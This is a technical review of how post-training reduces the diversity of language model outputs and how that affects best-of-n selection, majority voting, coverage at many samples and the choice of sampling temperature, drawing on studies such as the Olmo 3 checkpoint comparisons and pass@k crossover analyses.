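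For tasks with a final answer, researchers can also count the distinct answers. The count rises with the number of samples and does not reflect how often each answer occurs.

Two sets of outputs can have the same average embedding distance but very different Vendi scores. Suppose one set of sixteen outputs contains eight copies of each of two unrelated texts, while in another set every pair of outputs has a similarity of 0.467. Both sets have an average embedding distance of 0.533, but their Vendi scores are 2 and 7.7. Best-of-16 chooses between two distinct texts in the first set and among sixteen in the second. Embeddings can also fail to capture the most important difference between outputs. Two worked solutions that differ only in their final answers, 77 and 78, have almost the same embedding, though at most one of them is correct.

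### One model family, stage by stage

Some of the most detailed measurements are for Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* compares 13 of these checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarization, mathematics, code, short stories and questions on contested topics. The researchers sampled 16 responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.6, with about 500 prompts in most tasks.

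The checkpoints follow three routes from the same base model:

- Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. They went through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.
- Instruct models answer directly. They started from the Think model after its SFT, had another round of SFT on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, and then went through DPO and reinforcement learning.
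- RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table gives the change in average embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Think models lost most of their variety in SFT, before training used any preference data or reward. The researchers attribute this to the narrow range of the two teachers' outputs. For the Instruct models, a second round of SFT raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base level, and DPO then lowered it again. The Instruct row doesn't show this recovery. The recovery fits the explanation that broader data preserves more variety, but it doesn't prove it, since the two routes also had different starting points and all the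 models belong to one family.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. In the Instruct models, DPO removed 63% of the base model's diversity on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, and 2% on a set of realistic user requests. On GSM8K, DPO raised diversity by 21 percentage points and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37.

Averaged over all tasks, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective outputs in the base model to about 1.8 in the final Think and Instruct models. For short stories, it fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The base model would have looked more varied at its recommended temperature of 1, because the lower temperature used in the comparison reduced its embedding distance by 11%.

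By contrast, the n-gram score, which measures variety in wording, rose from about 0.43 to 0.58 on average over the 15 tasks in both the Think and Instruct models, although it fell on GSM8K and in code writing. For stories, Think's n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The researchers conclude that tuned models use varied wording for nearly identical content. But some of the rise could be because the base model repeats phrases within a story, which would also lower its n-gram score.

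If this explanation is right, most of the added repetition consists of semantic duplicates. The usual KL formula could then remain accurate for strings even though the range of content to choose from shrinks by nearly half.

The 93% for RL-Zero is limited evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity, because most of these models had changed little. They answered between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems correctly with one sample, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. One exception was a longer run with code rewards, which raised accuracy on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, from 1.6% to 66.5%, while embedding distance rose from 0.411 to 0.439. An average over sixteen samples can also miss the loss of rare solutions, such as the loss that lowered coverage at 256 samples in the experiments by Chen and colleagues.

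### Suppressing the reasoning

Think's answers might resemble one another because the model reaches a conclusion in its reasoning and then writes it up. To test this, the researchers started each response with an empty reasoning block, so the model answered directly. They excluded reasoning text from all their diversity scores, so the scores in both conditions measure only the final responses.

Without reasoning, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points on GSM8K and by 32 on both geometry and HumanEval, and diversity didn't recover on mathematics or code. The researchers conclude that the loss of diversity is in the model's weights, and that users can't reverse it by turning reasoning off.

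Their own figures for summarization are an exception. The table shows average embedding distances.

| Texts summarized | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| News (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| News (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |

Turning off the reasoning restored most of the lost distance for Reddit posts, but quality fell. On CNN/DailyMail, a judge model preferred Think's summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning on and 50% with it off. Some of the restored variety therefore probably comes from mistakes.

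### Fewer errors or fewer correct solutions

Tuning reduces variety harmlessly when it removes wrong answers. To separate this from a real loss of solutions, the researchers recomputed embedding distance using only correct responses. On IFEval, which tests instructions with checkable constraints, 83% of the total drop remained. The figure was between 57% and 64% on mathematics and below 10% on HumanEval.

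For MBPP, another set of Python problems, the paper gives 38%, but its table of distances implies 62%. From the base model to the final Instruct model, distance fell by 0.222 among all responses and by 0.138 among correct ones. The other 38% of the drop is due to removed errors. The HumanEval figure is also uncertain. In the paper's coverage results, the base model solved only 14% of those problems in sixteen attempts, so few problems had two correct base solutions to compare.

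Majority voting, which returns the most common final answer, gives a rough measure of how much varied samples improve accuracy. On GSM8K, a vote among sixteen samples raised the base model's accuracy from 56.0% to 80.4%, but raised Think's by only 0.4 percentage points, to 93.4%. Even with voting, the base model was less accurate than a single response from Think.

Think's limited room for improvement explains its small gain at least as well as the similarity of its answers, which is the explanation the researchers give. Every model had a correct answer among its sixteen samples for 94% to 97% of the problems, so no selection method could have added more than about 4 points to Think's accuracy. Voting added 24 of the 39 points the base model could have gained. A perfect selector would have raised the base model's accuracy to 94.8%, slightly above Think's result with voting, but would have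 needed sixteen samples per problem.

Comparing models with equal accuracy avoids most of this difficulty. On algebra problems, Think without reasoning and RL-Zero trained on mathematics both answered about 49% correctly with one sample. Voting added 7 percentage points for Think and 15 for RL-Zero, whose correct solutions were about twice as varied. The result of a vote depends on how often the correct answer appears for each problem and whether the wrong answers agree. Variety among correct solutions can't directly explain RL-Zero's larger gain, because they all count as votes for the same answer. RL-Zero also had a correct answer among sixteen samples for 79% of the problems, compared with 68% for Think.

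The HumanEval results matter more for selection than the average diversity scores do. With one sample per problem, the final Instruct model solved 81.2% of problems and Think solved 87.7%. With sixteen samples, Instruct produced at least one correct program for 98.2% of problems and Think for 95.7%, so a developer who could test every program would do better with Instruct.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, tuning lowered both coverage at sixteen samples, from 28.5% in the base model to 19.3% in Think, and single-sample accuracy, from 10.0% to 8.6%. Voting lowered accuracy for every model because the most common answer was often the misconception.

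### Fewer answers to unsolved questions

Training can also reduce the number of different answers to questions that a model still gets wrong. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base with GRPO on mathematics problems and recorded every answer the models gave to each question during training. They compared these with the same number of samples drawn from each model without GRPO training, counting mathematically equivalent answers as the same.

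The training runs solved questions faster at first than repeated sampling from the untrained model, but solved fewer in the end. They also produced fewer different answers per question, even for questions they had not yet solved.

That result is surprising because GRPO gets no reward signal from a group of answers that are all wrong. If learning on one question didn't affect the others, the model would keep answering unsolved questions as it did before training. Song and colleagues infer that the loss of diversity on solved questions spreads to unsolved ones.

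Each average covers only the questions that the model's own samples failed to solve, which weakens the comparison. The untrained models eventually solved more questions, so their remaining questions may have been harder and may have drawn a wider range of wrong answers. Losing wrong answers also does not necessarily hurt selection, since a reward model cannot select a correct answer from a set of wrong ones, whether the set contains three different answers or thirty. The lower number of solved questions is therefore stronger evidence of harm than the lower number of different answers.

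### Chat templates and similar models

The diversity of a model's outputs depends on the prompt as well as the weights. Chat models usually receive a request inside a template, a fixed layout with special markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested five instruction-tuned models on nine tasks, once with the template and once with plain text. Responses were more varied with plain text in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. On one story-completion task, removing the template doubled the average embedding distance between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses from 0.19 to 0.38.

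The special markers were only part of the cause. When the researchers removed them but kept the words "user" and "assistant", responses were still less varied than with plain text. With the full template, the model's next-token entropy was lower early in the response, which fits the idea that the template narrows the range of likely responses sooner. Users can therefore recover some diversity at inference time by changing the prompt format, at least on open-ended tasks, which limits the claim from the Olmo 3 experiments that they can't.

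Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, drew up to 32 responses to each of 805 questions and had a reward model choose the best. The template made the candidates less varied, but the selected responses were still better with it than without it at every number of samples. The model had learned to answer in the template's format, so plain prompts probably lowered average quality by more than the added variety could offset.

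A version fine-tuned on plain prompts from the start did better than the template version in the same test, so the template's loss of diversity brought no benefit in quality in this case. The plain-prompt version's stories were nearly as varied as those from the mismatched plain prompts (an average distance of 0.53 compared with 0.55) and more varied than the template's (0.42).

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found highly homogeneous outputs in tuned models across many families and sizes. If different models converge on the same content, pooling four samples from each of four models may offer little more choice than drawing sixteen from one.

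### Diversity among usable outputs

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) accounts for quality when measuring diversity, because variety among unusable responses is useless for most purposes. The researchers wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that specify the input to a function and let the model decide what the function does. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned a value. Two valid programs counted as the same if they gave the same output for every test input. The researchers drew 32 programs per task from models in the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, before and after different kinds of tuning.

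The preference-tuned models were less varied than the base and SFT models by embedding distance, but more varied by the measure that included validity. The results differ because preference-tuned models produced more duplicates among their valid programs than SFT models did, but a much larger share of their programs was valid.

Tuning can increase both the share of duplicates and the number of distinct valid programs. In a hypothetical example, a model writes 32 programs, of which 8 are valid, and those 8 are all different. After tuning, 24 of the 32 are valid, but only 12 of those are distinct. The share of duplicates among valid programs has risen from zero to half, but a reward model that rejects invalid programs can now choose among 12 distinct candidates instead of 8.

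The size of the improvement on code is hard to judge, because the score counts a valid program and an invalid one as different from each other. If 16 of 32 programs are valid and all 16 behave identically, the score is 0.52 out of 1, even though there is only one usable behaviour. The score for short stories avoids this problem by multiplying the difference between two stories by the quality of each. Preference-tuned models also scored higher on stories, although that result depends on a language model's judgement of both quality and similarity.

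### Models that vary too much

Most of these studies compare post-trained models with the base or SFT model, but Skobelev and colleagues compare them with people. They had four small instruction-tuned models answer questions from three opinion surveys as members of particular demographic groups would. For three of the models, the median ratio of model to human collision probability was between 1.6 and 2.9, so their effective number of answers was about a third to two thirds of the human number.

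The result was different for programming, where the researchers used graded similarity to compare the structure of model-written programs with that of accepted human solutions. Programs from two Gemma models were less varied than the human solutions, while those from two Qwen models were more varied. The lowest of the four median ratios was 0.74.

Fine-tuning on human responses eventually brought the ratios close to 1 from both directions, but small amounts of data could move them further away. Qwen3.5-2B started closest to human diversity on the surveys, but early in fine-tuning its ratio on one survey rose to 2.22, leaving it with less than half its original effective number of answers. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all twelve combinations of model and survey had median ratios within 10% of 1.

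The paper proves why enough data must have this effect:

|C_human − C_model| ≤ √KL(human ‖ model)

C is the collision probability. A divergence of 0.01 nats, for example, means the two collision probabilities differ by at most 0.1. A model that closely reproduces its training data must therefore also reproduce the data's diversity. This helps to reconcile the findings on SFT, because imitating a broad population can restore variety while imitating two similar teachers can remove it.

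### From diversity scores to selection

The common diversity scores do not measure the spread of quality that best-of-n relies on. Sixteen stories about different subjects can vary less in quality than sixteen versions of one plot.

The Vendi score can understate how much selection could improve accuracy, because very similar texts can contain different final answers. On GSM8K, the base Olmo 3 model had a score of 2.1, as if selection had about two outputs to choose from, but choosing perfectly among its sixteen samples would have raised accuracy from 56% to 94.8%.

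A model with a higher diversity score won't necessarily give better results after selection. The base model had 6.9 effective outputs and Think had 2.6, but a judge model preferred Think's stories to the base model's 97% of the time. If story quality is normally distributed with the same spread in both models, the average Think story is 2.7 standard deviations better. Picking the best of sixteen base stories would add only 1.77 standard deviations, so the selected story would still usually be worse than a single one from Think.

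Samples from one neutral prompt also can't show whether a model rarely gives certain answers by default or can't give them even on request. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) distinguish these cases in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, where they trained models to favour one side in questions about cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data.

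As training went on, the models also became less able to take the other side when instructed, mostly because they could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view. Extra training on that identification task restored much of the ability while largely preserving the default. Two models with equally repetitive samples could therefore differ in how much their answers change when a system varies its instructions to get different candidates.

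## Studies linking output diversity to the gain from selection

If a model's samples are alike, selection should add little. This is hard to test on real models because models that differ in output diversity usually differ in accuracy too, and accuracy also affects how much selection can help.

### Selection after reinforcement learning in WebGPT

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave an early sign of the problem. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer long questions from a Reddit forum by searching the web and quoting sources. They first trained it to imitate about 6,000 human demonstrations. They then trained a reward model on people's comparisons of answers and used it both as the reward for reinforcement learning (RL) and to pick the best of up to 64 answers.

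Human judges preferred the best of 64 answers from the imitation-trained model to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. They preferred a single answer from the RL model to that same baseline 58% of the time. Combining RL with selection brought little improvement over selection alone.

If RL had improved every answer by the same amount, the RL model would have kept its 58% win rate over the imitation-trained model when both used selection. On the Bradley–Terry scale, that win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.32 points. Selection added 0.75 points to the imitation-trained model's answers, which corresponds to a 68% win rate. If the two models were level after selection, then selection added only about 0.43 points to the RL model's answers.

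The researchers suggested two causes. RL and selection optimize the same reward model, which is easy to over-optimize. RL also lowers the policy's entropy, so repeated attempts explore less.

The two causes have different remedies, and the experiment didn't separate them. If the reward model was overused, the RL model's answers may still have varied in quality, and a new reward model trained on those answers could have recovered some of the gain. If the answers had become too similar, even a perfect judge would have gained little by choosing among them. Overuse is plausible here because the reward model's training data came mostly from the imitation-trained model and its selected answers, so RL may have moved the policy towards answers that the reward model scored unreliably.

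Part of the 68% may also have little to do with variety in the model's writing, because 64 attempts allowed the system to visit many more websites and judge afterwards which visits had been useful.

### Predicting the gain from sampled answers

Zhang and Li looked for a link between output diversity and the gain from selection across 56 configurations, each combining a model, a post-training method and a type of task. Forty configurations used mathematics problems and sixteen used programming problems. The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The six post-training methods were supervised fine-tuning, GRPO, DPO and three other preference-tuning methods.

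Each configuration produced 64 answers to each of 200 prompts at three temperatures. The researchers used a reward model to select the best answer, then tested how well simple statistics of the answers could rank configurations by how much selection improved accuracy. For each group of configurations that shared a model and a type of task, they made predictions with a formula fitted only to the other groups.

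The table gives rank correlations across the 50 configurations with complete data, or across the subset of those for which a statistic was available. A value of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Statistic | Rank correlation with the gain |
|---|---|
| Mean entropy of final answers | 0.889 |
| Agreement rate | 0.57 |
| Mean reward-model score | 0.57 |
| Mean log probability per token | 0.56 |
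| Overlap in wording (self-BLEU) | 0.31 |
| Accuracy of a single sample | −0.24 |

Answer entropy alone did as well as the researchers' predictor, which combines four statistics and scored 0.890. Entropy requires only the answers, but one of the four statistics requires an answer key. For each configuration, computing the statistics took about three minutes on a CPU, while scoring the answers with the reward model took about 30 minutes on a GPU.

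It is surprising that entropy predicts the gain better than the agreement rate does, because both measure how concentrated the answers are. The agreement rate is the share of sample pairs that match, which estimates the collision probability. A model that gives two answers with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 has an agreement rate of 0.58, and so does a model that gives one answer with probability 0.76 and 24 others with probability 0.01 each. Their entropies, however, are 0.61 and 1.31 nats. The second model's rare answers barely affect the agreement rate, yet best-of-64 will often find several of them. This could explain entropy's advantage, although the study doesn't test it. The advantage may also be smaller than it looks, since the 95% interval for the difference between the four-statistic predictor and the agreement rate runs from 0.03 to 0.61.

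The ranking remained accurate under several changes. When the researchers fitted the four-statistic predictor to gains from one reward model and tested it on gains from another, the correlation was 0.85. When they left out one post-training method at a time, the correlation ranged from 0.78 for GRPO to 0.94 for ORPO, a preference-tuning method. Higher temperatures could explain part of the result by raising both entropy and the gain, but not all of it, because an earlier predictor with 18 statistics had correlations of 0.85 to 0.87 at each temperature separately.

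The earlier predictor failed on programming tasks when the researchers fitted it only on other tasks. The correlation was −0.56, so the configurations it ranked highest tended to gain least. This is likely because the study counts two code samples as the same answer if they have the same function name and arguments, even if the functions behave differently. When a prompt already specifies the name and arguments, dozens of different programs can count as one answer.

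A high correlation also doesn't mean that raising a model's entropy would improve the selected answers. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on every prompt, and a perfect judge selects among 64 samples. Selection raises accuracy to almost 100%, a gain of about 10 percentage points. Damaging the model so that it is right only half the time, with scattered errors, would raise its entropy and increase the gain to about 50 points, but the selected answers would be no better.

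This explanation could still hold even though single-sample accuracy predicted the ranking of the gains poorly. The study used accuracy in a linear formula, which can't represent a gain that is largest at intermediate accuracies.

A comparison in *Revisiting Test-Time Scaling* by Chung, Hsiao and colleagues (2025) has the same weakness. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, to a reasoning model of the same size that was distilled, meaning trained on the output of a larger model. They call the method best-of-N, but it picks the most common answer.

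| | 2 samples | 256 samples | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 39.2% | 65.8% | 26.6 | 44% |
| Distilled | 65.2% | 80.8% | 15.6 | 45% |

The researchers suggest that distillation made the answers less varied and so reduced the benefit of sampling, but they didn't measure diversity. Voting removed almost the same share of errors from both models (last column, calculated from their figures), so the distilled model's higher starting accuracy is enough to explain its smaller gain in points.

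### More approaches at the same average quality

An experiment can avoid this problem by varying how diverse the candidates are while holding their average quality fixed. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with mathematical solutions. It counts two correct solutions as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools, set the problem up differently or take a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry.

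It is hard to tell from the text alone whether two solutions use the same approach. The researchers had people judge this for 80 pairs of correct solutions, and found that measures of wording and embedding distance sometimes placed two solutions with the same approach further apart than two with different approaches. This can happen because solutions to the same problem share much of their setup, and a paraphrase can change many words without changing the method. Such errors may be one reason word overlap predicted selection gains so poorly in Zhang and Li's study.

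The selection experiment had four steps:

1. A language model proposed up to four approaches to each problem. The researchers kept 469 problems with at least three approaches that were distinct and that a small model could carry out.
2. The model under test wrote many solutions following each approach.
3. The researchers formed sets of 4, 8 or 16 solutions that used one, two or four approaches, chosen at random.
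4. They applied best-of-n, majority voting and coverage to each set.

Because they chose the approaches at random, the expected accuracy of a single solution did not depend on how many approaches a set contained. For best-of-n, they used a reward model that scores each step of a solution, and took the lowest step score as the solution's score. The table gives accuracy in per cent for sets of sixteen solutions.

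| Model | Method | One approach | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Best-of-16 | 67.0 | 70.9 | 72.7 |
| | Voting | 58.1 | 62.9 | 64.9 |
| | Coverage | 81.7 | 84.6 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Best-of-16 | 46.5 | 51.4 | 54.9 |
| | Voting | 45.0 | 51.4 | 57.4 |
| | Coverage | 69.3 | 74.1 | 77.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Best-of-16 | 72.6 | 76.3 | 78.8 |
| | Voting | 65.2 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
| | Coverage | 83.9 | 87.3 | 89.2 |

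Using four approaches instead of one raised best-of-16 accuracy by 5.7 to 8.4 points. For all three models, eight solutions with four approaches gave better best-of-n results than sixteen solutions with one approach. This is the most direct evidence in this group of studies that variety itself helps selection, because a difference in average accuracy can't explain the gain.

Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time with one approach and never with another, so its average over the two is 30%. If four samples all use one approach picked at random, the chance that at least one is correct is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴), or 49%. If two samples use each approach, the chance is 1 − 0.4², or 84%, because the samples can't all use the approach that fails.

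The effect may be smaller in ordinary sampling. The one-approach sets are artificially narrow, because a model usually mixes approaches when it isn't restricted to one. In a separate measurement, sixteen correct solutions from Qwen2.5-3B covered an average of 2.3 approaches before training with GRPO and 1.8 afterwards, a much smaller change than from four to one. The problems were also unusual, since only about a third of the problems in the MATH training set and fewer than 1% of those in GSM8K had at least three workable approaches.

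The approaches also came from a stronger model than the models being tested. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own list of approaches, best-of-16 accuracy rose only from 74.6% with one approach to 75.8% with four, and the increase wasn't statistically significant. Voting and coverage improved by about two points each.

Trying more approaches helps only if the model can carry them out. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B to solve each problem in three different ways, and another copy to write one method in three formats. The first copy was 11.7 points more accurate on problems where the model could follow the alternative approaches. On 30 problems where only a stronger model could follow them, the difference was 3.5 points, and the confidence interval included zero.

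### What 256 samples contain

In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) analysed public records of repeated sampling. In one set, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model, answered each of 500 mathematics problems 256 times at a temperature of 0.8. For the median problem, the effective number of answers was about 13.

A single sample was right about 27% of the time. With 256 samples, coverage reached 88%, but majority voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, so its accuracy approaches the share of problems for which that answer is correct. On a problem whose most common answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more likely to fail.

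Variety among wrong answers affects voting but not coverage. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, so more than half of the vote's successes came from problems that it usually got wrong. If a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and fourteen different wrong answers 5% of the time each, the correct answer wins a vote over many samples. If the correct answer is still 30% likely but one wrong answer is 40% likely, the correct answer loses, although coverage is the same.

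The voting limit doesn't necessarily apply to selection with a reward model. Bay and Yearick's proof covers only voting, although they describe selection in general as capped, and they note that best-of-n depends on how well the reward model ranks answers. Best-of-n reaches the coverage figure if the reward model always ranks correct answers first, but ends up near the voting figure if it ranks common answers higher.

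A weak reward model can also do worse than voting. With four approaches and sixteen solutions, Lee and colleagues' reward model beat voting by 7.8 points on Qwen2.5-3B's solutions but trailed it by 2.5 points on Llama-3.2-3B's.

Bay and Yearick also derive a second limit, which is easy to misread as a limit on best-of-n. When several samples come from each problem in a benchmark, their results are correlated, because some problems are easier than others. With n samples per problem and a correlation of ρ, estimates of average accuracy are only as precise as if each problem had contributed

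n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. In records with 10,000 samples per problem, ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61, so those samples were worth only about two independent ones for estimating a benchmark score. A researcher who wants a more precise score should add problems instead of samples.

This limit doesn't restrict what selection can find for one prompt. Suppose a model solves half of the problems 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Because the problems differ in difficulty, the correctness of samples for the same problem has a correlation of 0.64. For estimating average accuracy, any number of samples per problem is therefore equivalent to at most 1.6 independent ones. Yet with sixteen samples per problem, a perfect selector would raise accuracy from 50% to 91% on average, since that share of problems would have at least one correct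 answer. Bay and Yearick found almost no dependence between repeated attempts at the same problem beyond its difficulty, with an estimated correlation of 0.0007.

### Where base and trained models cross

Coverage is also central to a dispute about whether RL on checkable answers adds new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that RL-trained models did better than their base models with one sample per problem, but worse with a few hundred. The paper concludes that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning, and that training often narrowed the range of problems a model could solve.

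With many samples, coverage depends mostly on the hardest problems that a model can still solve. Training can therefore raise the average success rate but lower coverage. Suppose a model solves two problems 1% of the time each, and training raises one success rate to 2% and lowers the other to zero. The average success rate is unchanged, but average coverage at 256 samples falls from 92% to 50%.

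*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that the base model must eventually overtake the trained one if training worsens performance across a well-populated range of very hard problems, and that no crossing occurs otherwise. On this account, the reported crossings and the contrary finding that long RL runs keep the trained model ahead can both be right, for different models and problems.

Some of the reported crossings may be noise or side effects of the test conditions. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, notes that coverage estimates at neighbouring sample counts reuse the same samples, so separate error bars at each count can't establish a crossing. Yang accepts a crossing only if a confidence band for the whole curve shows the trained model ahead at some smaller count and behind at some larger one. Of nine public RL-trained models tested with common limits on response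 length, one met this standard, narrowly, and none did after a correction for multiple tests.

The length limit greatly affected the results. A response that reached the limit before giving its final answer counted as wrong. The table compares DeepScaleR, an RL-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, with its base model on 1,000 problems.

| Token limit | Base responses cut off | DeepScaleR responses cut off | Crossing within 64 samples |
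|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | none |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | visible but not statistically supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | statistically supported |

The tight token limit hid the crossing by penalizing the base model's longer responses. This base model is the distilled model that Chung and colleagues tested with a limit of only 2,048 tokens, which probably cut off many of its answers too. That makes its measured gain from sampling in their comparison even harder to interpret.

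Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems, with a 32,000-token limit and up to 128 samples. Both 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base model, starting between about 11 and 63 samples. One of them was ProRL, which had undergone the long training that was supposed to prevent this. The data did not support a loss for the two 7-billion-parameter models, but 128 samples may be too few to show whether they would fall behind later.

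The clearest evidence comes from models that Yang trained from the same base model. All four versions trained with GRPO fell behind the base model at around 200 samples and stayed behind up to 4,096. A version trained on example solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

These losses came from a small group of problems. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. Training improved average results on hard problems, but the trained model never solved 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could solve. On these problems, its responses nearly always ended normally and gave the same wrong answer, which was often the base model's most common answer. Most of these problems stayed unsolved even when Yang gave the model up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution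 to continue from.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) predicts that losses at large sample counts will be concentrated in problems that the base model rarely solves, with a success rate between roughly 0.2% and 10%. Yang's results refine this earlier prediction by suggesting that most such problems improve, while a few collapse onto one repeated answer. No selection method can help with those few, because their samples contain no other answer.

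A result from computer graphics seems to contradict the early crossings. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, used GRPO to train Qwen-2.5-7B to write code that draws a described scene. The reward came from a separate model that measures how well an image matches a text. They compared checkpoints from different points in training by scoring each one's best drawing among N samples. Later checkpoints scored higher at every N tested, although their lead shrank as N grew. Straight-line fits put the crossing, where earlier checkpoints would catch up, between 10⁶ and 10⁸ samples, compared with the 10² to 10³ that they cite for mathematics.

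The comparison has several weaknesses. The crossing points are extrapolations. The baseline had already received 30 steps of training, so the curves don't show the effect of those steps. The same image–text model supplied both the training reward and the score, so part of the lead could come from learning what that model scores highly. The task also left much more room for improvement than mathematics did. On a test of drawings with several required features, the untrained model scored 8.8 out of 100 and the fully trained one scored 60.8.

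Even if the extrapolation is right, the two results may differ less than the sample counts suggest, because the number of samples the untrained model needs to catch up rises steeply with the improvement in the average score. Suppose scores are normally distributed and training narrows their spread by 20%. If training also raises the average by half of the original standard deviation, the untrained model catches up at about 100 samples. If training raises it by a whole standard deviation, the untrained model needs about two million.

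The trained model would usually be the better choice for best-of-16, since most of the supported crossings, where the base model overtakes it, are or could be beyond sixteen samples. The crossings in mathematics also assume a perfect selector. Selection with a reward model that often misses rare correct answers would gain less from the base model's extra coverage, so the base model might need many more samples to catch up, or might never catch up.

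## Experiments on sampling temperature

If a model's samples are too similar, the easiest fix to try is a higher sampling temperature, which needs no training. Whether it improves the selected answer depends on how fast sample quality falls as the temperature rises, how many samples the system draws, and whether the missing answers are still likely enough to appear.

### What temperature does to a distribution

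At temperature T, the sampler raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Odds of 100 to 1 between two tokens therefore become 10 to 1 at temperature 2. The table shows the effect on three complete outputs, each treated as a single token, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 at temperature 1.

| Temperature | Probabilities | Effective number | Chance that 16 draws include the rarest | KL from temperature 1 |
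|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.990, 0.010, 0.0001 | 1.02 | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 1.22 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.70, 0.22, 0.07 | 1.82 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.53, 0.30, 0.17 | 2.50 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

In *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, Jeong (2026) derives a general rule for this idealized case. A small increase in temperature makes an output more likely if its log probability is below the average for the outputs the model currently produces. At temperature 1 that average is −0.36 here, so the most common output, at −0.11, loses probability, while the other two, at −2.41 and −4.61, gain it.

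The last column matters when someone measures how far best-of-n has moved a model. For n = 16, the usual formula gives a KL divergence of 1.835 nats at any temperature, because it measures divergence from whatever distribution the samples came from. If the samples came from the model at temperature 2, the formula leaves out the change of temperature. Adding the missing 0.18 nats does not give the correct total, which depends on which outputs score highest. If the rarest output is the best and the most common is the worst, best-of-16 at temperature 2 is 3.33 nats from the original model, compared with 1.44 nats at temperature 1. The total is this large because selection mostly returns the output whose probability the higher temperature raised the most. If the most common output is the best, selection returns it almost every time at either temperature, and the KL is only about 0.11 nats.

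Some papers use "temperature" for a different setting, which controls how randomly one of the finished samples is chosen. In *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) pick a sample at random with probability proportional to e^(reward/T), which is soft best-of-n with β = 1/T. Ordinary best-of-n is the limit as T approaches zero. They find that the best T is lower when the reward is more accurate. Because this T doesn't affect what the model writes, the finding gives no guidance on how to set the sampling temperature.

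### Why quality eventually falls

A real model applies temperature separately at every token, so small risks accumulate over a long response. Suppose each step has one acceptable token with probability 0.999, and 1,000 unacceptable tokens share the remaining 0.001 equally.

| Temperature | Chance of a bad token at each step | Chance of 300 tokens without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.003% | 99% |
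| 1 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 1.2 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 9.1% | less than 1 in a trillion |

Each bad token is still very unlikely at temperature 1.2, but there are a thousand of them. Sixteen samples at that temperature have a 56% chance of including a clean response, which is lower than the chance for a single sample at temperature 1. Sampling errors matter less in real text, since most steps have several acceptable tokens and some errors do no harm. But the imbalance between a few likely tokens and many unlikely ones is realistic. In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) estimated that 0.03% of the vocabulary accounts for 90% of the next-token probability on a set of competitive programming problems.

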